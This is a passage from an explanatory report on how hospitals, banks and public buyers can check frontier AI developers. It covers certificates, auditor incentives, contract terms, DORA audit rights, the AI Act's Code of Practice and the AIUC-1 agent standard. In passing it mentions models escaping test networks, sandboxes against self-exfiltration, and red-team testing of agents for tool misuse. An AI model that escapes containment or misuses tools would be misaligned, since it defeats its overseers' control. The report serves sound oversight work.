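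| ISO/IEC 27001 | The developer | A certification body it hires | Documents, interviews and samples of records | The developer manages security in an organised way |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer | A certification body it hires | The same, for the management of AI risks | The developer has a process for AI risk and mostly follows it |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI questionnaire, first level | The Alliance writes the questions; the developer picks the service | Nobody outside the developer | The developer's answers | The developer makes these claims |

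### What the three developers promise to hold

Google makes the firmest promise in its standard data terms, the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. It promises to maintain ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, a yearly SOC 2 report and a SOC 3 report (a shorter version for the public) for its "Audited Services". Google lists these services online and may remove a service from the list only if it discontinues that service. The hospital should check that the list includes the Gemini product it wants, since a certificate for Google's data storage is little evidence about a new AI service.

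OpenAI states in its services agreement that it "has completed audits" of the security of its business services, and offers customers the latest reports once a year. The clause covers only past audits and doesn't oblige OpenAI to commission another. TrustAtlas lists a SOC 2 Type II report for the company. The agreement covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT for Clinicians and other business services, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI warns that preview and evaluation versions have not had the same auditing, so the reports may not apply to a model that a hospital tries out in preview.

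Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) says that external auditors examine the company every year against established standards, and it gives a SOC 2 report as an example of what customers can request. Anthropic also announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The addendum comes automatically with Anthropic's commercial products, such as the Claude API and Claude for Work. According to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, it doesn't cover customers who use Claude through another company's platform. Those customers depend on the platform's terms.

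Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in its audit clause, so either company could let a certificate lapse after the hospital signs without breaching that clause.

A developer could also earn every document in the table without any outsider judging whether a model was safe to release. Suppose its testers find that a new model gives worrying help with biological weapons and ask for two more weeks of tests, but the chief executive releases the model anyway. A SOC 2 auditor who samples changes to the live system will look for an approval and find the chief executive's. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is more likely to notice a problem, and should report a breach if the company's own procedure required the extra tests and the auditor examined that release. The auditor would have nothing to report if the procedure left the decision to the chief executive.

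The developer hired the accountants to answer a different question, so this is not their failing. The reports are still somewhat useful for safety, because staff who are careless with access to customer data will probably be careless with access to model weights too. But the certificates the hospital receives are not evidence that anyone has checked for dangerous capabilities.

### The company under audit pays the auditor

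The developer chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Suppose an auditor earns $60,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for about five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it reduces the auditor's expected revenue by about 0.3 × $300,000 = $90,000. The formula for when a vendor gains by lying, G > p × F, also applies to the auditor, where G is that $90,000, p is the chance of exposure and F is the other business it would lose in a scandal. A large firm with $5 million to lose has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 1.8%, while a small firm with $300,000 to lose has one only if the chance is above 30%.

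These figures are invented, but they suggest why the auditor's name matters. Accountants also risk their licences and must follow professional rules, and many take pride in their work. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, and investors still find the audits useful. The arrangement is weakest when the vendor wants a document quickly and its customers only want one for their records, because then nobody involved gains from a thorough audit.

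In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software for obtaining such documents, of exploiting this weakness. The writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then rubber-stamped. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve, valued at $300 million, disputed the claims and attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) says that Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, asked its founders to leave in early April. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it may benefit from Delve's troubles.

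These are allegations, and Delve's reply explains part of them, since auditors who use the same criteria will produce reports with much the same wording. But templates would not explain invented evidence or conclusions that an auditor never reached. If the accusations are true, the people who relied on those reports had only the vendor's own claim with another firm's name on it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may also be liable for them.

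The hospital can partly protect itself by confirming that the accounting firm is licensed and that a recognised body has accredited the certifier. It can also check that the report describes the developer's actual systems. If the report would fit any software company equally well, the hospital should call the auditor.

### The standard contract

The contract determines what the hospital can do if any of this turns out to be false. The OpenAI terms below come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the newer version keeps mandatory arbitration and the cap on damages.

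| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main warranty | The services will match their documentation in all material respects | The company has authority to sign, and signing breaks none of its corporate rules |
| Most it will usually pay | The customer's payments in the previous 12 months | The customer's fees in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to that cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and promises to cover certain claims by others | Promises to cover certain claims by others |
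| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material | 30 days' notice |
| How the customer can leave | After a serious breach that OpenAI fails to fix in 30 days, or after certain changes | At any time |
| Disputes | Private arbitration | Private arbitration |

OpenAI's warranty looks like the more useful of the two. Its definition of "documentation" includes documents that OpenAI makes publicly available, so a customer might argue that the warranty covers what OpenAI publishes about a model's test results. However, OpenAI promises only that its *services* will match the documentation. The hospital would have an argument if OpenAI wrote that a model refuses certain requests and the model didn't. But if OpenAI wrote that a team had tested the model for six weeks when the team had taken two, the service might still work exactly as described, and the warranty might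 not help.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that the model's answers are accurate. OpenAI's terms are much the same, apart from the warranty. Such terms are reasonable for a language model's answers, but neither company guarantees even that it ran a particular test on a particular date.

The caps also limit what a developer would pay for breaking a promise. If the hospital spends $20,000 a month, it can usually recover at most $240,000, however large its loss. Both companies also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, though OpenAI lifts that exclusion if it fails to maintain the security measures it promised. The main exception to both caps is for claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers worried about copyright suits and developers accepted the risk, which suggests that developers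 will take on open-ended liability if enough buyers insist on it.

Customers can't easily combine their claims either. Anthropic's customers waive class actions, and OpenAI's must bring disputes individually. If 1,000 customers each lost $3,000 because of the same false statement, their total loss would be $3 million, but each would have to decide whether $3,000 was worth going to arbitration for. Because the proceedings are private, other customers might never hear about a successful claim.

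### Audit rights that stop at customer data

All three developers allow customers some kind of audit, and Anthropic's terms are the most generous. The hospital may inspect Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the data terms, normally once a year, if the two sides agree on the scope and the hospital pays. It may use the results only to meet its regulators' audit requirements or to confirm that Anthropic is complying with the data terms. If an inspector noticed that Anthropic had skipped a weapons test, that finding would fall outside the agreed scope, and the hospital would have trouble using it.

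OpenAI's (2025) data processing addendum allows audits only to the extent that data protection law requires them. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead. Google also allows an inspection if privacy law requires one, but it may charge a fee and object to the hospital's choice of auditor. Otherwise the hospital can "conduct an audit" by reading Google's certificates and SOC reports, which means relying on an auditor that Google appointed.

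A developer with thousands of customers has a good reason to offer one shared report, since it can't host an inspection for each of them. Separate inspections would also let many strangers into systems that the developer is supposed to keep secure. The trouble is that the shared report covers what the developer chose to include, and no customer can widen it alone. (Banks in Europe have stronger audit rights in law.)

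Promises about security and incidents also focus on customers' data. In its contract's security measures, OpenAI (2024) promises to encrypt this data, log requests for access to it and restrict which employees can reach the systems that hold it. Anthropic must tell customers within 48 hours of learning of a security breach affecting their personal data, but not if a model escapes from a test without touching that data.

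### A test of the promises: Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first frontier safety framework. In the original version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

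Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument, because a company that falls far behind loses influence over its competitors and may lose the ability to study the most dangerous models. But the old promise was valuable because it applied even when it was hard to keep, and pausing is hardest in a close race. The new condition is also harder to check, since an outsider would have to know what rivals had not yet released. OpenAI's 11-day halt later in the year showed that a developer can stop briefly in a competitive market, though a long pause would be a far greater sacrifice.

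If the hospital had chosen Anthropic in 2025 partly because of the pledge, it would have had little legal ground for complaint under the standard terms. Anthropic's list of the documents that form its contract includes its usage policy, data terms and prices, but not the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's contract likewise includes its usage policies but does not name its safety framework. The companies' rules on how customers may use a model are therefore binding terms, but their rules on when they may release one are not.

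A customer's lawyer could try two other clauses. Anthropic warrants that performing the contract will not violate its "corporate rules", and the lawyer could argue that these include a safety policy, though the phrase more naturally refers to a company's bylaws. Anthropic also promises to obey the laws that apply to providing its services, so if it ignored its published framework in violation of California's Senate Bill 53, it might also breach the contract. The second argument is stronger, but it would only help if Anthropic had violated the policy in force. The law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, and Anthropic had openly replaced its own.

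The hospital could still leave, because Anthropic's customers may end the contract at any time without giving a reason. Its main difficulty would be rebuilding its software around another model. If an OpenAI customer in the same position had committed to a minimum spend and $400,000 remained unpaid, it would owe that money immediately on leaving, unless it left because OpenAI had breached the contract. A change to a safety framework outside the contract would probably not count as a breach.

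### What a large customer can change

Developers do negotiate their terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that GSA approved for federal buyers on 30 April 2026 shows what a large customer can get beyond the standard terms. It requires OpenAI to keep providing the service during a dispute and to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service. The liability cap doesn't apply to fraud or to deaths and injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. Agencies don't have to go to private arbitration or cover OpenAI's losses from claims by others.

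Ordinary customers may leave if OpenAI seriously weakens its security measures, but they must give notice within five business days of the update. A hospital that found out in the second week would miss the deadline. For federal buyers, the five days begin when they become aware of the update.

The main warranty is the same in both versions, and neither it nor the security clauses add anything about testing models for dangerous capabilities. GSA used its leverage to negotiate terms on money, disputes and continuity of service. Other large buyers may have done better, but outsiders can't tell. For example, the software company ServiceNow and OpenAI did not disclose the terms of their three-year deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026).

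When OpenAI is the customer, its *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to keep audit records for every system they use to serve it. After a security incident, suppliers may also have to reimburse OpenAI for legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to apply its safeguards to all people, systems and processes that handle confidential data. These requirements concern security rather than AI safety, but they make it hard for OpenAI to object in principle to a contract that tells a supplier how to work.

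A large hospital group could borrow from such terms. The table gives sample subjects for clauses, each with an existing term that resembles it.

| Subject | What the clause could require | Existing term to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer follows an attached, dated copy and gives notice before weakening it | For US agencies, Anthropic attaches its data terms to the order and fixes the version at the start date |
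| Tests before release | The customer receives the dates, methods and results of dangerous-capability tests before it switches to a new model | OpenAI supplies its security audit reports on request |
| Incidents | The developer reports serious safety incidents anywhere in its systems within 48 hours | Anthropic's notice of personal-data breaches |
| Outside check | An auditor acceptable to both sides sends its findings directly to the customer | Google's right to object to a customer's auditor |
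| Right to leave | The customer owes no further minimum payments if the developer weakens or breaks the framework | OpenAI's exit right when it weakens security |
| Damages | The developer pays a fixed sum for a false safety statement, outside the usual cap | The exception for intellectual-property claims |

The hospital probably won't get everything in the table. Developers will resist handing over detailed test results, partly because a description of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous. An auditor could instead read the full results and tell customers only whether the developer had followed the attached method. A fixed sum will also be hard to get.

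If the hospital has little leverage, the first and fifth clauses are the ones to ask for. They put almost no burden on an honest developer while it keeps its policy. They would also have given a customer a way to respond under its contract to a change like Anthropic's, even if the developer still had the right to make it.

The hospital can negotiate again at renewal. A few months ahead, it should ask for the new SOC 2 report and check whether the developer has narrowed the scope or the auditor has found new failures. It should also compare the current safety framework with the copy it saved when it signed. OpenAI's customers must give notice at least 30 days before the next term if they don't want to renew, so a review that starts in the final month is too late to affect the negotiation. Before the notice deadline, the hospital should also have tried its software with a second developer's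 model, because the first developer has little reason to make concessions to a customer that can't leave.

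## European buyers' rights in law: bank audit rights and the AI Act

A hospital may choose to try a second developer's model before renewing its contract, but a European bank may be legally required to prepare for a possible exit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, including some that an ordinary customer would struggle to get. The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers themselves, and a few of these benefit the companies that build on their models.

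### What a bank's contract must contain

DORA (text on EUR-Lex) distinguishes contracts by how much the bank depends on the service. Any contract for information and communication technology (ICT) services must describe the service and state where the supplier will process data. It must also require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's regulators and to help, free or at a price agreed beforehand, when an incident affects the service.

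Article 30 adds much stronger terms if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with financial law. The supplier must grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, anyone the bank appoints, and the bank's regulator. Inspectors may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must also take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

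The two sides may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, so "unrestricted" is slightly too strong a word. AI developers could often raise this objection, since an inspector who reads server logs may see other companies' prompts.

Under Article 28, the bank must be able to end the contract after a significant breach, after changes that could affect the service, if the regulator can no longer supervise the bank effectively, or if there is evidence of weaknesses in the supplier's "overall ICT risk management". This last ground seems the most useful for AI safety because it isn't limited to the systems that serve the bank. A developer whose model had escaped from a test network would have trouble arguing that its overall risk management was sound. The bank does not need to have suffered a loss to use this ground. For critical functions, the bank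 also needs a tested exit plan, and the contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

### When a certificate can replace a visit

Under DORA, not every bank has to visit every supplier. A supplementary regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, also lets banks use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports where appropriate, but they may not rely solely on these over time.

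A bank that uses an audit report must still check that the report covers the systems and controls the bank considers important, that it is up to date, and that the auditor is competent. The auditor must also have tested whether the important controls worked in practice. A SOC 2 Type I report would therefore not be enough, because it covers only the design of the controls.

The bank must have a contractual right, which the hospital lacks, to ask the supplier to cover other relevant systems in its reports. For example, a group of banks could ask a developer to include the network where it trains unreleased models. They would have to explain why that network matters to their own risk, and the developer could refuse, but the banks would also have the right to do their own audit.

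Banks can use pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier inspect it jointly or appoint someone to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious inspection of a frontier developer costs €600,000 in specialists' time. A single bank might not want to pay that, but 30 banks could pay €20,000 each, and the developer would host one team instead of 30. Pooling would also help because few people can judge whether a developer tested a model well. DORA requires banks to verify that their auditors have the right skills when a service is technically complex, and pooling would let them share the few who do.

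A pooled audit also removes much of the conflict of interest in a SOC 2 report, because the customers choose the auditor. Banks that badly want to keep using a model might still prefer not to find problems. DORA lets the smallest financial firms (fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets) agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent party that the supplier appoints, which brings back part of the conflict.

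### A bank that uses a frontier model for credit decisions

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a frontier model through an API, and the model's assessment largely decides who gets a loan. The API access almost certainly counts as an ICT service, which DORA defines as a digital or data service provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. According to Mondaq's *BaFin's Expectations For ICT Risk Management And The Use Of AI*, the German regulator BaFin takes a similar view in non-binding guidance and expects firms to apply their existing third-party risk rules to AI systems, particularly large language models. If the bank instead downloaded a model's weights once and ran them on its own servers, the developer might not count as an ICT service provider, because it would not be providing anything on an ongoing basis.

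The bank itself assesses whether the function is critical. If the model handles thousands of applications a day and the bank has no staff to take over, a failure could stop its lending, so the function is probably critical. If the model only drafts summaries that a loan officer could easily write, the bank could reasonably conclude that the function isn't critical. The compulsory audit right therefore depends on how the bank uses the model and has little to do with how dangerous the model is. A bank that wants to avoid an argument with a developer also has a reason to classify the function as not critical. However, it must record its decision in a register of technology contracts, which its regulator can ask to see.

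**Buying through a cloud provider.** The audit right in Article 30 applies to the company that signed the contract, in this case the cloud provider. DORA also requires the contract to state whether the provider may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions, and the bank must assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service. Under a separate EU regulation on subcontracting (2025/532), the bank must check beforehand that a subcontractor will grant it the same access. In practice, this means a flow-down clause that the cloud provider has to persuade the developer to accept.

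The developer might also deny that it is a subcontractor. If the cloud provider runs the model on its own servers and the developer never handles the bank's requests, the developer could argue that it has licensed a component and provides no ongoing service. DORA's definitions don't clearly settle this. A bank that cares about the developer's practices would be safer with a direct contract or a written right of access to the developer.

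DORA treats the audit right as part of the bank's right to monitor the supplier's performance, so an inspection has to relate to the service in some way. The bank's inspectors could reasonably ask how the developer tests a new version of the model before it replaces the one that assesses loans. They could also ask who can copy or alter the weights, since tampering might change the bank's decisions.

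It is less clear whether the bank's audit rights cover the isolation of test environments. The bank could argue that a model that escapes a research network might reach the systems that serve customers. The developer would answer that the two networks are separate, and the inspectors could reply that they need to verify this. But they would struggle to justify requesting the results of biological-weapons tests, which don't affect the bank's lending. They could find out who approves the version the bank uses, but probably not who can stop the release of a model the bank will never buy.

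This is a reading of the text, and practice may differ. Banks seldom publish their audits of suppliers, so outsiders can't easily tell how often banks have inspected AI developers or what they asked to see. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, by lawyers who have advised technology suppliers on banks' demands, offers some evidence that banks are asking questions. It says that requests come from compliance and risk teams as well as purchasing departments. The lawyers expect banks to ask frontier developers about the governance of model development, known failure modes, incidents and subcontractors, and they predict that these checks will come to resemble those banks already make on cloud companies. A question about the governance of model development is closer to safety than most of what the hospital's security team would ask, but a bank that doesn't check the answer gets only another attestation.

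### Supervisors who inspect the supplier themselves

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, securities and insurance, designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they start from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. The case for designating an AI developer therefore gets stronger as more banks record it as a supplier of critical services.

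The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. The list had no specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and this was still true in early December 2026, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. A supplier can apply for designation itself, and might do so because banks find it easier to buy from a company that supervisors already examine.

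Once the authorities designate a supplier, one of them becomes its lead overseer. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes. It assesses the company's risk management, governance, incident reporting and testing of its ICT systems. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. If T is its annual turnover, the most it could owe is about

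0.01 × (T ÷ 365) × 182 ≈ 0.005 × T

or half a percent of a year's turnover. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion would owe at most about €250 million. This is a lot of money, but a company determined to keep its training methods secret might pay it.

The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that opens its files and then ignores the overseer's recommendations. In serious cases, however, national authorities can ultimately require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier, as PwC Legal notes. That would hurt a developer much more than a fine if banks were a large part of its business.

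The overseer's powers are weakest outside the EU, where most frontier developers do their research. It may inspect premises there only if the supplier consents, the local authority does not object, and the visit directly relates to services for European financial firms. It therefore cannot make a surprise visit to a training cluster in California. If it cannot inspect, it must rely on the facts and documents it has and take the refusal into account in its recommendations.

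Oversight may reach some AI services sooner through the cloud companies. Google sells its Gemini models through a cloud business that is already on the list. The overseer can also recommend that a designated company not use a subcontractor from outside the EU for critical functions if the overseer sees a clear and serious risk to financial firms or financial stability. This gives it some influence over developers it does not oversee directly.

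The European Supervisory Authorities say in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (31 July 2026) that they have begun adding AI-related risks to their methods for examining critical suppliers, and that they expect examinations in 2027 to reflect them. They encourage financial firms to assess, monitor and enforce cybersecurity standards across their whole supply chain. But in the statement they are mainly worried about attackers who use AI against banks, and they do not ask banks to find out whether their AI supplier tests for biological-weapons capabilities.

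In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on suppliers. It covers many of the same subjects as the European rules, including audit rights and subcontractors, but does not have the force of law. It advises a bank that can't get the terms it wants to consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, find another supplier, or negotiate as a group with other customers. An American bank could therefore decide to sign with a developer that refuses an inspection, which a European bank could not lawfully do for a critical function.

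### What the AI Act gives companies that build on a model

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do, and meet their obligations. A bank that builds its credit-scoring system on a frontier model is entitled to this documentation.

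Annex XII sets out the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable-use policy, the technical means needed to integrate the model, and information about the type and origin of the training data. This is mostly what an engineer needs to build a product. The list does not include the results of dangerous-capability tests, which developers of the most capable models must document for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The developer may also protect its trade secrets. A customer that buys a finished product gets no documentation from the model's developer under this article, because it isn't building a product with the model.

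Article 25 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. A company that supplies a component for such a system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Frankfurt bank could therefore insist on more than the developer's standard terms. But the agreement has to cover only what the bank needs for its own duties, such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The article does not create a general right to audit the developer.

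The bank will have to wait for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The documentation duty in Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

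### The Code of Practice and who gets to read the reports

The AI Act sets extra duties for the most capable models, and the EU's Code of Practice describes a way to fulfil them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code closest to the safety processes a customer might want. Its chairs wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

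A signatory commits to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It writes the criteria itself, as in any frontier safety framework, but it must define measurable risk levels in advance, include a safety margin, and justify all of this to the AI Office. It must also protect unreleased weights and use sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems.

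| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Tests before release | Results, sample outputs and the reasons for going ahead, normally by the release date | A high-level summary, on the same condition |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, or an explanation of why nobody outside took part | Whatever the evaluators publish |
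| Security | The attackers the company aims to resist, and its defences | A high-level description of the defences, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing, unless the contract or another law requires notice |

The developer must have outside evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff's testing, with two exceptions. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it started looking early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that second case, it must treat the lack of an outside test as a further source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

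The European Commission defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's definition, which does not rule out financial dependence. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less strict about security, calling for outside reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. A developer that overrates its security team is therefore likely to conclude that it doesn't need an outside review.

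Customers can't enforce these commitments directly, because signatories make them to the regulator. Enforcement depends on the AI Office, and the chapter's chairs warned in 2025 that it needed many more experts. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, with significantly higher pay than usual to attract them.

A customer could still use the code in its own contract without asking for secrets. For each model the customer uses, the contract could require the developer to state in writing when it gave the AI Office its report, whether an outside evaluator tested the model and, if not, which exception applied. The AI Office would already hold much of the evidence for or against these statements, though the customer might need a court's help to obtain it.

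### Model clauses for public buyers

European public bodies can also use model contract clauses when they buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the Commission published an updated set in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others. The full version commits the supplier to broadly the same requirements that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Public bodies are not legally required to use the clauses, and a supplier can try to negotiate their removal.

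The clauses bind only the company that signs them. If a city buys a benefit-claims system from a software firm that uses a frontier model, the promises come from the firm, not the model's developer. The firm would need matching terms from the developer to be sure of keeping its promises, and it may have no more bargaining power than the hospital. Even if the developer signed the clauses, they would cover little of how it tests or contains its other models, because they focus on the system the city is buying.

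### What a statutory right adds

DORA strengthens banks' bargaining position with AI developers. Without it, a developer could refuse one bank's request for inspection rights and lose only that customer. Under DORA, every European bank that wants to use the model for a critical function must ask for the same right, and no bank can give it up for a better price. A bank's negotiator can also truthfully say that the law does not allow her to sign without the clause.

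Article 30 binds the bank rather than the developer, so a developer could decline to sell to banks for critical functions or forbid such uses in its terms. But it would then lose that business across the European financial sector, and any rival that accepted inspections could take it. Putting the right in law also means that small banks don't have to negotiate for it. A regional bank with 200 employees gets the same clause as Deutsche Bank, although it will probably need a pooled audit to make much use of it.

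DORA is of limited use for AI safety because lawmakers designed the rights it gives banks to keep them working when their technology suppliers fail or come under attack. Lawmakers could use the same mechanism for other processes, for example by requiring every contract for a frontier model in a critical function to give inspectors access to the developer's records of dangerous-capability tests. Banks have little reason of their own to ask for those records, but a compulsory clause would oblige them to.

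## Buyers and insurers writing a shared standard: AIUC-1 and PACT AI

Under DORA, a European bank can get an audit right without relying on its own bargaining power. Most other buyers have no such law, but they can try to get a similar effect by agreeing on what to ask for. A startup that insures AI agents (systems that take actions such as issuing refunds) has written AIUC-1, a standard that vendors can be audited against. PACT AI, a coalition whose members include hospitals and retailers, formed in 2026 to promote independent checks.

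### Why one buyer rarely moves a developer

A developer that cares only about money will accept a customer's demand if

q × R > C

where q is the chance that the customer leaves if refused, R is the profit the customer brings, and C is the cost of meeting the demand. Suppose an outside review of the developer's tests would cost $5 million, and a large customer brings in $2 million of profit. The developer will refuse even if that customer is certain to leave. But if 40 such customers ask for the same review, and each has a 30% chance of leaving, the developer stands to lose 40 × 0.3 × $2 million = $24 million, so it will agree. If the 40 customers each want a different review, the cost could rise to $200 million and the developer will refuse again. Buyers therefore need to agree on one set of demands. They could also split the cost of checking the answers, as banks can with a pooled audit.

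The weak point is q, because a hospital may need months to switch models and can't switch to another frontier developer if they all refuse. Each buyer would also like the others to hold out while it gets the newest model.

A little evidence suggests that some customers reject vendors over safety. 张 (2026), in *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了*, quotes an employee of a Chinese model developer who says customers commonly delay signing, ask for a new evaluation or choose another vendor because of safety. This is one unnamed source, who was mainly talking about whether a model carries out the customer's tasks reliably and under control. Customers might care much less about how the developer tests for biological-weapons capability.

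JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has tried to pressure suppliers on its own. In April 2025, its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to software suppliers in general, urging them to put security ahead of rushing out new features. The letter does not bind anyone, though a bank of that size can follow up in its contracts. Observer also names JPMorgan, along with Microsoft, among the companies that gave input on the shared standard AIUC-1.

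### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. According to press-release text carried by TechIntelPro, its founders include people who have worked at organisations such as Anthropic, and they developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance. A certificate covers a particular agent, such as a customer-service bot, not everything the vendor does.

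AIUC attached the July 2026 version of the standard to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That version contains 51 active requirements in six areas. Some are optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent does.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
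|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent with malicious inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

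Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers look for weakness to malicious inputs, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts, unsafe use of tools, and other serious risks specific to the agent. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

If an agent withstood all 5,000 attacks, and these were a random sample of the attacks it would later face, a buyer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 3 ÷ 5,000, or 600 failures per million attacks. Real attackers will look for methods that the testers didn't try, so the buyer should be less confident than this.

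Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first accredited audit firm, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's practices with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the vendor to close them.
3. AIUC runs the technical tests.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

AIUC then issues the certificate. Other firms are entering the market. Sensiba has provisional accreditation as an auditor, and BSI advertises the service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

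Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) records an AIUC-1 certificate for the software company UiPath. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and the voice company ElevenLabs say they have one too. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, followed in May 2026, but none of these four companies is a frontier developer.

AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said of Fieldguide's certificate that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Buyers should instead go by what AIUC told the Financial Stability Board two months later, that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

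### How much of the standard reaches the model's developer

Suppose the hospital buys an appointment-booking agent from a software firm that built it on a frontier model. Two of AIUC-1's requirements would affect the firm and the model's developer very differently.

Requirement D004 covers the agent's use of tools. Every three months, outside testers try to make the agent do things it has no authority to do, such as opening another patient's record or cancelling a whole day's appointments. They test the product the hospital will use, including the permissions the software firm has given it. If the agent fails, the firm might fix this by removing a permission, and the model's developer might never hear about it.

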